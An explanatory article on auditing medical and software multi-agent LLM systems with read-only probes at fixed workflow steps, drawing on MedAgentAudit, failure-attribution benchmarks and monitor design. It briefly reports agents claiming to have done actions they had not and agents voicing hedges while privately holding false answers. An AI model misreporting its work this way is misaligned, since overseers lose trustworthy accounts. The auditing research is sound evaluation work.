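# Auditing Multi-Agent AI Systems with Probes at Fixed Interaction Steps

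## What a probe at a fixed interaction step is

A multi-agent system is a set of language-model agents that exchange messages to complete one task. Each agent receives a role (such as radiologist, programmer or chairperson), instructions and a record of earlier messages, and returns text. Developers build these systems to answer medical questions and write software, among other uses, and usually judge them by the final answer. Auditing with probes at fixed interaction steps means examining the work that leads to that answer. Auditors choose points in the workflow beforehand and check for particular kinds of failure at each one, so that they can tell where an error entered and how it reached the answer. *MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of six medical multi-agent systems, is the fullest example. It first appeared in October 2025, and the researchers rewrote it in 2026.

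### Three specialists and a clamp

In an invented example, three agents play a pathologist, a radiologist and a surgeon. They receive a photograph of a tissue specimen with a dark band across it and must decide whether disease caused the band. Option A is yes, option B is no, and A is correct. The workflow has three interaction steps, which are defined points where an agent produces output.

| Interaction step | Who writes | What the writer receives | Handoffs into the step |
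|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Each specialist, alone | Photograph and question | None |
| Review | Each specialist | Photograph, question, own analysis and the two colleagues' analyses | Six |
| Synthesis | The synthesiser | Question and the three reviews | Three |

A handoff is the moment one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input. The synthesiser is the agent that merges the others' views into one report or answer, and here it works from text alone. The merging agents in the 2025 version of the study by Gu and colleagues also worked from text alone, and on image questions they had only what the vision models had written. A round is one pass through the discussion steps, and real systems often need several. MedAgents and ColaCare, two of the six systems that Gu and colleagues audited, draft a synthesis before the review and repeat the cycle until the reviewers agree or the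 rounds run out.

All three specialists answer A in the analysis step. The surgeon adds that an instrument can crush tissue and leave a band like this one, but reports no instrument. The pathologist reports a surgical clamp at the edge of the specimen, but the photograph contains no clamp. This false report introduces the error, which has done no harm so far.

In the review step, the surgeon treats the clamp as fact and blames it for the band. The radiologist, who has both analyses, reaches the same conclusion, as does the pathologist, who now has the surgeon's remark about crushed tissue. All three switch to B. None of them rechecks the photograph, although two of the analyses disagree about whether it shows an instrument. This survival of the error through discussion is called persistence. The synthesiser then writes that the specialists agree on a clamp injury and answers B. This step,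 in which the merged answer adopts the error, is called consolidation.

Gu and colleagues recorded a similar case in a real run, on a question from PathVQA, a public set of questions about pathology images. The first analysis chose the right option but described a surgical clamp that was not in the image. The agents later agreed unanimously on the wrong option. Many of the consequential errors in the study arose at handoffs. The researchers' explanation, which is plausible, is that a claim's origin is harder to see once the claim has moved into another agent's context, and that later agents respond to the accumulated dialogue instead of the case.

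### Why the final answer is not enough

An accuracy score for the clamp case records only that the system answered B and that B is wrong. The score would be the same if all three specialists had misread the band from the start, if the pathologist had held out for A and the synthesiser had sided with the majority, or if the synthesiser had garbled three correct reviews. These faults need different repairs (a better vision model, a different merging rule, a better synthesiser), and the score doesn't help in choosing between them. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, describe the same problem in teams of programming agents, where a bad final output may result from a missed constraint, a weak handoff or a tool error much earlier in the run.

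A correct answer can also hide a fault. If the surgeon in the example had not mentioned crushed tissue, the invented clamp would still be in the pathologist's analysis, but no agent would have reasoned from it. The system would have answered A and been scored as correct, even though it could invent another instrument in a case where that changes the answer.

Most evidence that this is common comes from single models. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the reasoning that GPT-4V, an early image-reading model, gave for its answers to a medical journal's picture quiz. The preprint reports that the model chose correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians, but its rationale was flawed in 35.5% of the cases it got right, most often in its reading of the image.

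GPT-4V is long out of date, but Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found evidence of the same pattern in newer models. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as a misstated policy or a claim to have done something the agent had not done. No model completed more than 24% of tasks successfully and without a violation in all four attempts. These figures are less certain than the existence of the problem, because GPT-5 judged the violations while also being one of the models under test, and the researchers found flaws in the benchmark when they read 131 cases themselves.

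Accuracy scores have a further problem when used to evaluate teams of agents. They credit the collaboration for every correct answer, even when it contributed nothing. In the 2025 version of their study, Gu and colleagues observed that many cases were correct because every agent had the right answer before the discussion began.

### Trace, probe and auditor

An audit works from a trace, which is the recorded sequence of prompts, replies, messages and tool calls in one run. Seyedghorban and colleagues build their traces from spans. Each span records one operation, the agent responsible for it and the phase of work it belongs to. In their demonstration system, a planner sends a plan to a coder, for a total of two model calls and one handoff. The clamp case is also small, but it has seven model calls and nine handoffs.

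A trace shows what the agents wrote and in what order, but not whether they were allowed to write it. The position paper *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes this distinction by separating auditing from observability and monitoring. It defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility based on the available evidence.

A probe supplies the check. It is attached to one interaction step and consists of a question about whether a named failure occurred there, together with the material needed to answer it. The name matters: a failure mode is a defined type of fault in the collaboration, and it can occur even when the final answer is right. "Fixed" means that the designers choose the steps and the questions before the run and keep them the same for every case that reaches those steps, so that the counts are comparable. Three probes would cover the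 clamp case:

- At each analysis: does the description contain a finding that the photograph does not?
- At each review: does the review leave a contradiction between colleagues unresolved?
- At the synthesis: does the answer rest on a claim that no review checked against the photograph?

If the probes are answered correctly, the analysis probe gives a yes for the pathologist and a no for the other two specialists, which identifies the point of entry. The review probe gives three yeses, and the synthesis probe gives one. The analysis probe works only if whoever answers it has the photograph. Someone who had only the synthesiser's inputs would see three specialists agreeing and have no reason for suspicion.

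The auditor is the model or person that answers the probe's question and takes no part in the task. Gu and colleagues use a language model that returns a yes or no with its reasoning. The distinction between probe and auditor matters because a well-framed probe can still get a wrong answer. For example, a vision model used as the auditor may report a clamp where there is none, just as the pathologist did.

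In interpretability research, the word "probe" has a different meaning. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines it as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual form as a lightweight classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes the model's activations as input and predicts, for example, a word's part of speech. Such a probe needs access to the model's internals. The probes in a workflow audit test behaviour at the level of messages, so they also work on a system whose models are available only through a commercial interface, but they cannot detect information that a model encodes and never puts into words.

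### Reading, asking a copy, and writing in

A read-only probe receives a copy of the interaction and returns nothing to the agents. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which describes an observer for a working agent system, states that the observer "never mutates what it observes". In the clamp case, the auditor would receive the pathologist's analysis and the photograph and record a yes, and the review would continue unaffected. However, such a probe can examine only what the agents happened to write.

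Questioning a separate copy of an agent gets further. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss one factual question for sixteen rounds while up to three of them kept asserting a false answer. After each round the researchers put the question to every other agent in a separate call. The call carried the agent's persona and its record of the last five rounds, and the reply never entered the chat. The method works because, in this set-up, an agent's state is its context: copy the context and you have copied the agent. (An agent that keeps files or runs tools has state elsewhere, and a faithful copy would need that as well.)

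With three attackers present, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of the turns in which they had encountered the claim, but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. In one run, an agent named Grace privately gave the false answer that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies. In the chat she only asked about the discrepancy between Orchies and Amsterdam, so a read-only probe would have found a hedge instead of the false answer.

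To test whether the copies were only summarising the discussion, Huang and colleagues went back to the saved transcripts and asked again, this time for each agent's own answer. Of the false answers, 86.4% stayed false. The researchers use "belief" to mean only the answer an agent gives from its current context, and they caution that wording the question differently could shift the rates somewhat.

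The remaining option is to write into the live conversation. Gu and colleagues did this in one part of their 2025 design, where the auditor listed contradictions between agents and inserted them into later prompts to make the agents deal with them. In the clamp case, the auditor might insert a note that two analyses disagree about an instrument and ask the agents to address it. Quite possibly someone would then check the photograph and the answer would stay at A. That would be good for the patient, but the audit would have measured how the system performs with the auditor's help. Writing into the conversation suits experiments on causes, where researchers plant a known error to learn what the system does with it. It doesn't suit observing the ordinary process, because it changes that process. In the 2026 version of the study, the auditor reads at predefined steps without altering the execution.

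### What "without altering the process" requires

Comparing the text of one run with the probes to the text of one run without them can't show whether the probes changed anything, because two runs without probes will usually differ as well. Language models normally pick each next token (a word or piece of a word) by a weighted random draw, and one different token early in an analysis changes what later agents read.

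The same prompt can produce different outputs even when the random draw is switched off. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server commonly processes one user's prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and that the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and so slightly change the scores from which the model picks a token. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) removed that cause by sending every request alone, and still found that reusing cached computation from earlier requests could change the output.

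Probes leave the process unaltered if, for a given case, each possible run is as likely with them as without them. The text of two runs can differ even when this holds, and a single identical pair would be only weak evidence that it does.

For a read-only probe there is an argument from construction. Write x for the case and y₁, y₂, … for the agents' successive outputs. The probability of a whole run is the product

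p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

in which each factor is the probability of one output given the case and what came before. If the probe adds nothing to any agent's input and leaves alone the model, its settings and the rule for ending the discussion, every factor keeps its value and so does the product. The argument is only as good as its conditions, and a shared memory, a time limit or an auditor that loads the same server could break them.

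So a test is worth having. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built one for a neighbouring problem, which is whether a company that sells access to an openly published model is really serving that model. They draw a sample of outputs from the published weights and another from the service, and ask whether both could come from one distribution. Put runs without probes in the place of the first sample and runs with probes in the place of the second, and the method carries over. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, needs a measure k of how alike two outputs are; theirs counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Then

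MMD = average k within the first sample + average k within the second − 2 × average k between them.

If the distributions are the same, outputs resemble each other as much across the samples as within them, and the value is close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a higher value, one can shuffle the outputs between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled value is at least as high. With about ten outputs per prompt and a 5% rate of false alarms, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that the model had been compressed or watermarked. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision. A pass therefore means that any difference was too small to detect with that many runs. Gao and colleagues used texts of 50 tokens, which are far shorter than a discussion among agents.

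*DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests of this kind with checks that compare outputs under a shared random seed. A shared seed removes differences due to random sampling, but not the numerical differences caused by batching and caching.

Checking whether probes alter a system's behavior also requires choosing what to compare. If the measure k registers only whether the final answer is right, it would not detect probes that changed every review but left accuracy the same. A test sensitive to any change of wording would need a great many runs. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) proposes a sensible middle, which is to compare runs on properties relevant to the process. In the clamp case, those would be how often an analysis mentions an instrument that is not there, how often the specialists change their answers in review, and how often the synthesis repeats the invented finding.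 Checking the probes would mean running the case many times with them and many times without, then comparing those rates along with the final answers.

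## How a read-only audit is built into a workflow

Auditors need a list of failures before they can attach probes. In the 2026 version of their study, Gu and colleagues drew up their list by examining logs of the six systems. They then attached probes for those failures to new runs on different questions, so they were not counting failures in the same cases they had used to define the categories.

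### From 3,600 logs to ten failure modes

The logs came from running the six systems on six public question sets. Three contain only text: MedQA (licensing-exam questions), PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts) and MedXpertQA (harder specialist questions). The other three pair each question with an image. PathVQA, the source of the real clamp case, uses pathology images, while VQA-RAD and SLAKE use radiology scans. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the 1,800 text logs and Gemini-3-Flash the 1,800 image logs.

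Reading 3,600 discussions by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers took 20 logs for each pairing of a system with a question set, 720 in all, and had GPT-5.2 read them first. The model received the question, any image, the correct answer, the system's answer, a summary of how that system is meant to work, and the whole discussion in order. For every error it found, it returned a short label, a reason and a passage from the log as evidence. Two clinical experts with experience in AI then reviewed the labels and merged them into ten failure modes.

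| Phase | Failure mode | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | Factual hallucination | An agent reports a finding that contradicts the case, such as a lesion that isn't there |
| | Modality neglect | An agent answers an image question without using the image, or describes the image without answering the question |
| Discussion | Role-task mismatch | The system recruits the wrong specialty, such as a dermatologist for a chest X-ray |
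| | Failure to activate specialist knowledge | An agent with a specialist's title writes only what a non-specialist could, or refuses the task because of its title |
| | Repetition of initial views | An agent restates an earlier conclusion and adds no evidence, check or correction |
| | Unresolved conflicts | Earlier messages contain incompatible claims about one clinical fact, and the agent carries on without addressing them |
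| Synthesis and decision | Minority suppression | A minority has the right answer, and the merging agent adopts the majority's wrong one |
| | Authority bias | The merging agent accepts a claim because of its author's role, its length or its jargon, without checking the case |
| | Contradiction neglect | The merging agent reports agreement among colleagues whose reasons can't all be true |
| | Self-contradiction across rounds | The merging agent reverses its own earlier conclusion without new information or a stated reason |

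Some of these definitions are narrower than their names suggest. Minority suppression, for example, requires a dissenter who is right. In one VQA-RAD case, the radiology agent correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but two colleagues called them normal. The synthesiser acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant and still sided with the other two, which counts as minority suppression. In a PathVQA case, three specialists gave the same wrong answer, and the auditor correctly recorded no minority suppression because nobody had dissented. The invented clamp case would also pass this check, since the three specialists moved from A to B together.

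Unresolved conflicts and contradiction neglect both involve incompatible claims, but the auditor looks for unresolved conflicts in the text of an agent in the discussion and for contradiction neglect in the text of the synthesiser, which merges the agents' views. Contradiction neglect can go unnoticed when the vote is unanimous. In a MedXpertQA case about lymph nodes in oesophageal cancer, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible staging rules, and the synthesiser attributed the differences to terminology.

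To test whether the list was complete, the researchers drew a further 360 logs for two clinical experts to annotate independently. The experts ticked whichever of the ten modes they saw and could describe any other failure in a text box, but they found no new kind. The researchers report agreement on 330 logs that both experts annotated. It averaged 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and was lowest for authority bias, at 0.65.

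This is decent evidence that trained readers can apply the ten categories, but weaker evidence that the list is complete. Readers who start with ten categories are likely to fit what they see into them. The extra logs also came from the same two models as the logs used to build the list, while the audit added four more models. The list could not have included a failure that occurs only in one of those four. Gu and colleagues expect that systems with tools or access to patient records may fail in other ways.

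### One judgement from start to finish

For the audit, the researchers took 100 new questions from each set, 600 in total, and ran every question through all six systems, once with each of four models, for 14,400 runs. In each run, one model played every agent. The auditor was always Gemini-3-Flash, which was also one of the four models tested.

One of the PubMedQA questions was whether there is a "July effect" in major cancer surgery, meaning worse results in the month when new trainee doctors start work. The abstract reported that, after adjustment, overall complications and deaths were no higher in July, but blood-related complications were. In round 1, the three specialists in the ColaCare system, running on GPT-5.2, answered maybe, yes and no. The synthesiser chose yes, treating the blood-related complications as at least some evidence of an effect. In round 2, all three specialists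 cited the same findings and answered maybe. The synthesiser also switched to maybe, without explaining why the same evidence now supported a different answer.

The round 2 synthesis is the step that triggers the probe for self-contradiction across rounds. This probe can't run in round 1, when there is no earlier synthesis to compare with. The auditor receives three things:

- a standing instruction that it is a medical consultant auditing a team of medical AI agents;
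- the case itself, here the question and the abstract;
- the new synthesis, together with the syntheses and decisions from earlier rounds.

A loading routine works back through the rounds from the audited step and collects the earlier opinions, reviews and intermediate syntheses. For probes that need the whole discussion, this history grows quickly. By the second synthesis in ColaCare, it contains eleven texts: six analyses and three reviews by the three doctors, plus one synthesis and one decision. The history stops at the audited step so that the auditor can't use a later message or the final answer as a hint, whereas GPT-5.2 had access to both when it coded the logs.

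The probe then directs the auditor to judge whether the agent "changes its diagnostic conclusion or factual observation without a valid medical justification". The prompt lists three failures: an unexplained reversal, switching back and forth between two conclusions, and denying a visual feature that the agent had previously confirmed. The agent passes if its view stays stable or if it gives a specific reason, drawn from the team's discussion, for changing it.

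The auditor replies in JSON, a structured text format that software can read, with one field for its reasoning and one for a flag, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The template puts the reasoning first, so the model writes its argument before the verdict. In the July case the flag was 1, and all three clinical experts who later judged the same step agreed.

The flag records an unexplained reversal, not a wrong answer. The correct answer was "no", so the synthesiser was wrong in both rounds. If it had given a specific reason from the discussion for changing its answer to "maybe", it could have passed this probe and still been wrong.

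To check for a factual hallucination, the auditor compares one agent's text with the original case. The paper's methods section describes these checks as isolated from the rest of the discussion, although the supplement describes the context for every prompt more loosely, as the case plus the interaction history. Isolation seems the better design, because an auditor that had also read two other agents' endorsements of the clamp might be more likely to see one in the photograph.

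Minority suppression is harder to judge because the auditor has to know who was right. The prompt defines it as a failure that "occurs ONLY when three conditions are met simultaneously": the agents disagreed, the minority was correct, and the merging agent adopted the majority's incorrect view. The prompt lists the question, any image and the discussion as the material to judge from. It doesn't mention an answer key, so the auditor apparently has to work out the correct answer itself, on questions hard enough that the agents disagreed. The clinical experts who checked the auditor's judgements could see the correct answer.

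### Where the probes sit in ColaCare

ColaCare is a convenient example because all ten probes fit into its workflow. MedX Lab, the Peking University group that hosts the audit's code, lists ColaCare among its projects, so the researchers were partly auditing their own group's work.

| Step | Who writes | Failures checked in every round | Added from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role assignment (once, at the start) | The system | Role-task mismatch | None |
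| Analysis | Each doctor, alone | Factual hallucination, modality neglect | Repetition of initial views, unresolved conflicts |
| Synthesis | The synthesiser | Minority suppression, authority bias, contradiction neglect | Self-contradiction across rounds |
| Review | Each doctor | Failure to activate specialist knowledge, repetition of initial views, unresolved conflicts | None |
| Decision | The decision-maker | Minority suppression, authority bias, contradiction neglect | Self-contradiction across rounds |

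Suppose ColaCare received the clamp photograph. The role assignment would pass the audit because a pathologist, a radiologist and a surgeon are a reasonable team for a tissue specimen. At the analysis step, the auditor would flag the pathologist's mention of a clamp as a factual hallucination.

ColaCare's synthesis comes before the review, so all three doctors would still answer A, and the synthesiser probably would too. If the synthesiser repeated the clamp as an established finding, the auditor could flag authority bias, because that probe's prompt covers a synthesiser that adopts a specialist's description of an image without showing that it has inspected the image itself. The auditor would then have recorded the error while the answer was still right.

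In the review step, which comes next, the auditor would flag an unresolved conflict if a doctor wrote that the clamp explains the band but ignored the surgeon's report of no instrument. If the doctor merely agreed with the draft, the auditor would flag repetition. A doctor who went back to the photograph and reported no clamp would pass both probes, and the decision-maker would then have a written objection to address. If the decision-maker ignored it and reported that everyone agreed, that would count as contradiction neglect.

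If the auditor assesses each doctor's text separately, a first round with three doctors requires 21 judgements (six on the analyses, three on the synthesis, nine on the reviews and three on the decision), plus the check on roles. The agents write only eight messages in that round. A second round adds 29 judgements.

The placement of audits also affects how to interpret the failure rates. Over two rounds with three doctors, the auditor checks for repetition nine times: at three reviews, three second-round analyses and three more reviews. If it finds one repetition, the per-audit rate, which divides failures by checks, is one in nine, or 11%. The per-case rate counts a case as failed if the auditor finds the failure at least once, so it is 100% for this case. Longer discussions therefore give a system more chances to fail on the per-case measure, even if each message is just as good.

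### What the architecture makes measurable

Gu and colleagues had to fit the probes to each system separately. Only ColaCare and MedAgents have a place for all ten.

| System | How it reaches an answer | Modes with a probe | Modes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColaCare | Analysis, synthesis, review and decision, in rounds | 10 | None |
| MedAgents | Much the same, with specialists recruited for each case | 10 | None |
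| MAC (Multi-Agent Conversation) | Open debate among general experts under a supervisor | 9 | Role-task mismatch |
| HealthcareAgent | A preliminary analysis, safety reviews and one final report | 8 | Role-task mismatch, self-contradiction |
| MDAgents | Depends on how difficult a moderator agent rates the question | 7 at most | Repetition, unresolved conflicts, self-contradiction |
| ReConcile | Discussion among general medical agents, then a weighted vote | 5 | Role-task mismatch and all four synthesis-and-decision modes |

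Most of the gaps exist because some systems lack the step where a given failure could occur. For example, a system can't assign the wrong specialty if it assigns none, or contradict an earlier report if it writes only a final one.

In ReConcile, by contrast, the harm can occur without leaving any text to audit. Its agents analyse the case independently, read one another's answers and explanations, and update their own answers. The software then adds up the votes, weighted by confidence. If two agents choose B with a confidence of 0.7 each and a third chooses A with 0.9, B wins a simple weighted sum by 1.4 to 0.9. If A is correct, a wrong majority has overruled a right minority, as in the ventricles case, but no synthesiser has written anything for the auditor to examine.

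The missing figure for minority suppression in ReConcile therefore doesn't mean that the system protects minority views. A short script with the answer key could count the votes in which a correct minority lost, and it would be cheaper and more reliable here than a language model. The script would measure the outcome, whereas the probe for the other systems examines how a merging agent handled the disagreement.

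MDAgents uses collaboration only for some questions, which its moderator sorts into basic, intermediate and advanced. A single agent answers the basic ones, so there is no collaboration to audit, and Gu and colleagues leave those cases out of the failure rates. Intermediate questions go to several specialists working in parallel and then to a decision-maker. Advanced questions go to a sequence of teams, each with a leader who merges its members' views, and the auditor checks the leaders as well as the final decision-maker.

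As a result, the MDAgents rates cover only the questions that the moderator classified as needing a team, while ColaCare's rates cover easy and hard questions alike. A higher rate for MDAgents could mean worse collaboration or just harder questions, so a fair comparison would have to restrict ColaCare to the same questions. The exclusion also leaves fewer than 14,400 runs with a collaboration to audit.

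The same probe may measure slightly different things in different systems. Failure to activate specialist knowledge is defined as reasoning that doesn't match an agent's specialist role. ReConcile's agents have no specialist roles, so the researchers compare their clinical depth with that of a generic language model. HealthcareAgent's preliminary analysis comes from a general doctor. Its rate for this failure is 91.44%, probably at least partly because the system never asks for a specialist's analysis.

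Authority bias is similarly difficult to audit on image questions. A synthesiser that receives only text, like the one in the clamp example, can't check a specialist's description against the photograph as required. The designer who withheld the image is at fault for this. A synthesiser could also describe the image convincingly without having seen it, and an auditor reading its text might accept the description.

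### Building an audit for another workflow

The same method should also work in workflows outside medicine. For example, a hypothetical software team might have a planner that turns a customer's request into a plan, a coder that writes the program, a tester that runs it and reports the results, and a release agent that writes a summary for the customer.

The auditor first lists the workflow's steps, including what each agent receives and writes. If the release agent receives only the tester's report and not the raw test results, it can't catch a mistake in the report. The list should also cover steps that only some runs reach, such as a second attempt after a failed test. When software makes the decision at a step, as in ReConcile's vote, a script is usually the right check.

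Each step then needs a question that someone can decide from the material available.

| Step | Question for the auditor | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Does the plan omit a requirement in the request? | Request and plan |
| Code | Does the code omit an item in the plan? | Plan and code |
| Test report | Does the report list a failed test as passed? | Raw test results and report |
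| Release summary | Does the summary contradict the test report? | Test report and summary |

An audit question should have an answer that competent reviewers can agree on. The minority suppression prompt is a better model than "Is this a good plan?", which two competent reviewers could answer differently without either being wrong. The prompt breaks the failure into three conditions, all of which must hold, and lists near misses that don't count, such as a minority that was wrong or a team that was unanimously wrong. The boundary for specialist knowledge is much less clear, because it depends on what a layperson could have written. A sensible trial before the audit is to have two people answer the same question about the same material. If they often disagree, the question needs rewriting.

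The auditor's context should contain enough to answer the question and nothing from after the step. Without the raw test results, the third probe could only check whether the report sounds plausible. The auditor could reason backwards from the bad outcome if the context included the customer's later complaint. The designer must also decide whether to give the auditor the correct answer when one exists. Having it makes some judgements easier, but it may encourage the auditor to find fault with every step of a run that ended badly, and it usually isn't available in real use.

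Finally, the auditor's output has to stay out of every agent's input. The software can pass the auditor a copy of the step and write the reply to a separate log that nothing in the workflow reads. If the auditor crashes or returns a malformed reply, the software should leave a gap in the log and let the run continue unchanged, because stopping or restarting the run would alter the process being audited.

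Gu and colleagues run their auditor alongside the agents but separate from them. Their paper describes this separation but doesn't show the code that enforces it. They say their public repository includes the auditor, so a reader would need to trace its replies there to confirm that none reaches an agent.

For another workflow, it would be simpler to run the audit after the agents finish. A read-only probe uses only the material that existed at its step, so an auditor given a saved trace cut off at that step sees exactly what it would have seen live. Nothing the auditor writes can reach the agents, because they have already finished. Live probes are worth the extra trouble mainly when someone wants to stop a bad run before it ends.

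Some auditors are meant to affect the result. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) describes AgentAuditor, which arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree, examines the points where it splits, and decides which branch has better support. This decision replaces the majority vote, so adding AgentAuditor changes the system being audited. The change could help when a minority is right, but an error that every agent shares creates no split to examine. The points AgentAuditor checks also vary from case to case, so its findings can't supply failure rates for fixed steps.

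## What finished transcripts show, and what fixed probes miss

The main alternative to placing probes in a workflow is to record everything the agents do and judge it afterwards. In the clamp case, someone would save the photograph, the prompts and the seven replies, and a reader would look for the fault later. That reader would know that the system answered B and that B is wrong, information unavailable to any probe during the run.

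### What changes when the judging waits

A read-only probe can run on a finished transcript without losing information, as long as the log is complete and is cut at the probe's step. But a live probe can receive anything that passes through its step, including an image or a web page, while a replay has only what the software kept. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and concluded that even detailed logs may lack the evidence a later analysis needs. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that when researchers replayed existing agent logs through an automatic monitor, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. For rules that depended on earlier events, the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action.

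Live auditing can also raise an alarm during a run, and long runs leave time for one. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of long agent runs with the root error marked, the median number of steps from that error to the end of the run ranges from 24 to 186, depending on the task source.

An auditor that raises alarms during a run has to be far more accurate than one that only counts errors afterwards. Auditing ColaCare's first round with three doctors takes 21 judgements on the agents' texts. If the auditor wrongly flagged 5% of sound texts and its mistakes were independent, about 66% of faultless rounds (1 − 0.95²¹) would set off at least one alarm. Someone reading the finished transcript can weigh all 21 judgements before acting.

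Reading a finished transcript also lets auditors judge earlier steps by what happened later. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model. For each failed run with an advisor, the researchers asked whether relevant guidance had been available and whether the agent's later actions reflected it. A probe at the moment of advice could show only whether the guidance was available, because the agent would not yet have acted on it.

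### Naming the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind of hindsight. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. By the count in *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), 126 of the logs come from teams assembled by an algorithm and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

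The task is to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. A mistake at step t meets this condition if correcting it changes Z from 1 to 0, with the earlier steps left unchanged and the later ones allowed to adjust.

In the clamp case, that is probably the pathologist's analysis, because without the reported clamp the specialists would have had little reason to switch from A. Correcting only the radiologist's review would still have left two votes for B. A probe at the analysis step could flag the invented clamp, but it couldn't show that the clamp would determine the outcome.

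Three experts labelled the logs by reading and discussing them, which took about 84 hours in total. Zhang, Yin and colleagues then gave the same task to GPT-4o in several ways. In one, the model received the whole log at once. In another, it judged the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, which is close to a fixed probe with one very broad question.

The study's headline figures are 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent, using a method that reads the whole log, and 14.2% in naming the step, using a method that goes step by step. Each figure is an average across both kinds of log and across runs with and without the correct answer supplied. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would name the right step 11.6% of the time.

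In August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reported the best result up to then on the algorithm-assembled teams and a tie for the best on Magentic-One. The researchers also reran the old step-by-step method with a current model, Claude Opus 5. The percentages below are for judges that did not have the correct answer.

| Method and model | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
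|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Step by step, Claude Opus 5 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

Hindsight made GPT-4o much better at naming the agent but did not help it name the step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding one detail in a long text. That is a weakness of the model reading the text, and better models have reduced it. Most of the gain in step accuracy since 2025 came from changing the model while keeping the method. On the Magentic-One logs, the new method's advantage over step-by-step reading with the same model is two logs out of 58.

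Exact agreement with a label may be too strict a test. In *DeFA* (2026), step-by-step reading with three models found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the 184 logs, but came within three steps in about 60%. The second figure overstates accuracy, though, because a window of seven steps covers most of a ten-step run. For this reason, Zhang, Yin and colleagues reported tolerances only for the longer logs.

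The labels are uncertain too. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently classified each of 536 failures and marked its location, and a fourth then settled the answer. All three fully agreed with the final answer in only 35% of cases, and none of the three did in 19%. An automated judge that misses the official step may therefore have picked one that a competent human would also pick.

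A judge can also pick the right step without having found the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on every benchmark it examined, a predictor that never checked one step against another could match or beat GPT-4.1. As a simple safeguard, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes crediting a method only for its improvement over the best of three rules that ignore the text: always guess the first step, the middle one or the last.

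None of this measures how well a live monitor would work. Who&When contains only failed runs, but a live monitor would mostly watch runs whose outcomes are still unknown, many of them going well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers its taxonomy as a basis for early detection, but that taxonomy also comes only from incorrect runs.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find more than one error per run. It contains 148 traces in which people marked the errors, and the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. TRAIL's strictest measure counts a reported error only if both its location and its category match a human annotation (*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, 2026). The software-repair traces come from a single agent, so TRAIL only partly tests how well models interpret collaboration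 between agents.

By October 2026, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) had introduced a much better reader, an agent called Sauron that investigates a trace through limited queries over several sessions. On the larger part of TRAIL, Sauron running on GPT-5.6 Sol beat the best earlier method by 19 percentage points on the strict measure. It cost two to three times as much as methods that read each trace in one or two calls. When Sauron ran on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, it still beat those methods running on Sol, and it cost about half as much.

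### Questions nobody had planned to ask

Researchers can also use a saved transcript to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the agents ran. One example is the logs behind MAST, a list of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they built the list by analysing more than 200 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification (41.77%), misalignment between agents (36.94%) and inadequate verification (21.30%). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists most of the modes, including ignoring another agent's input, withholding information and approving a wrong result.

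Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the list. *Ask Your Advisor* reports 94% agreement between the model and experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

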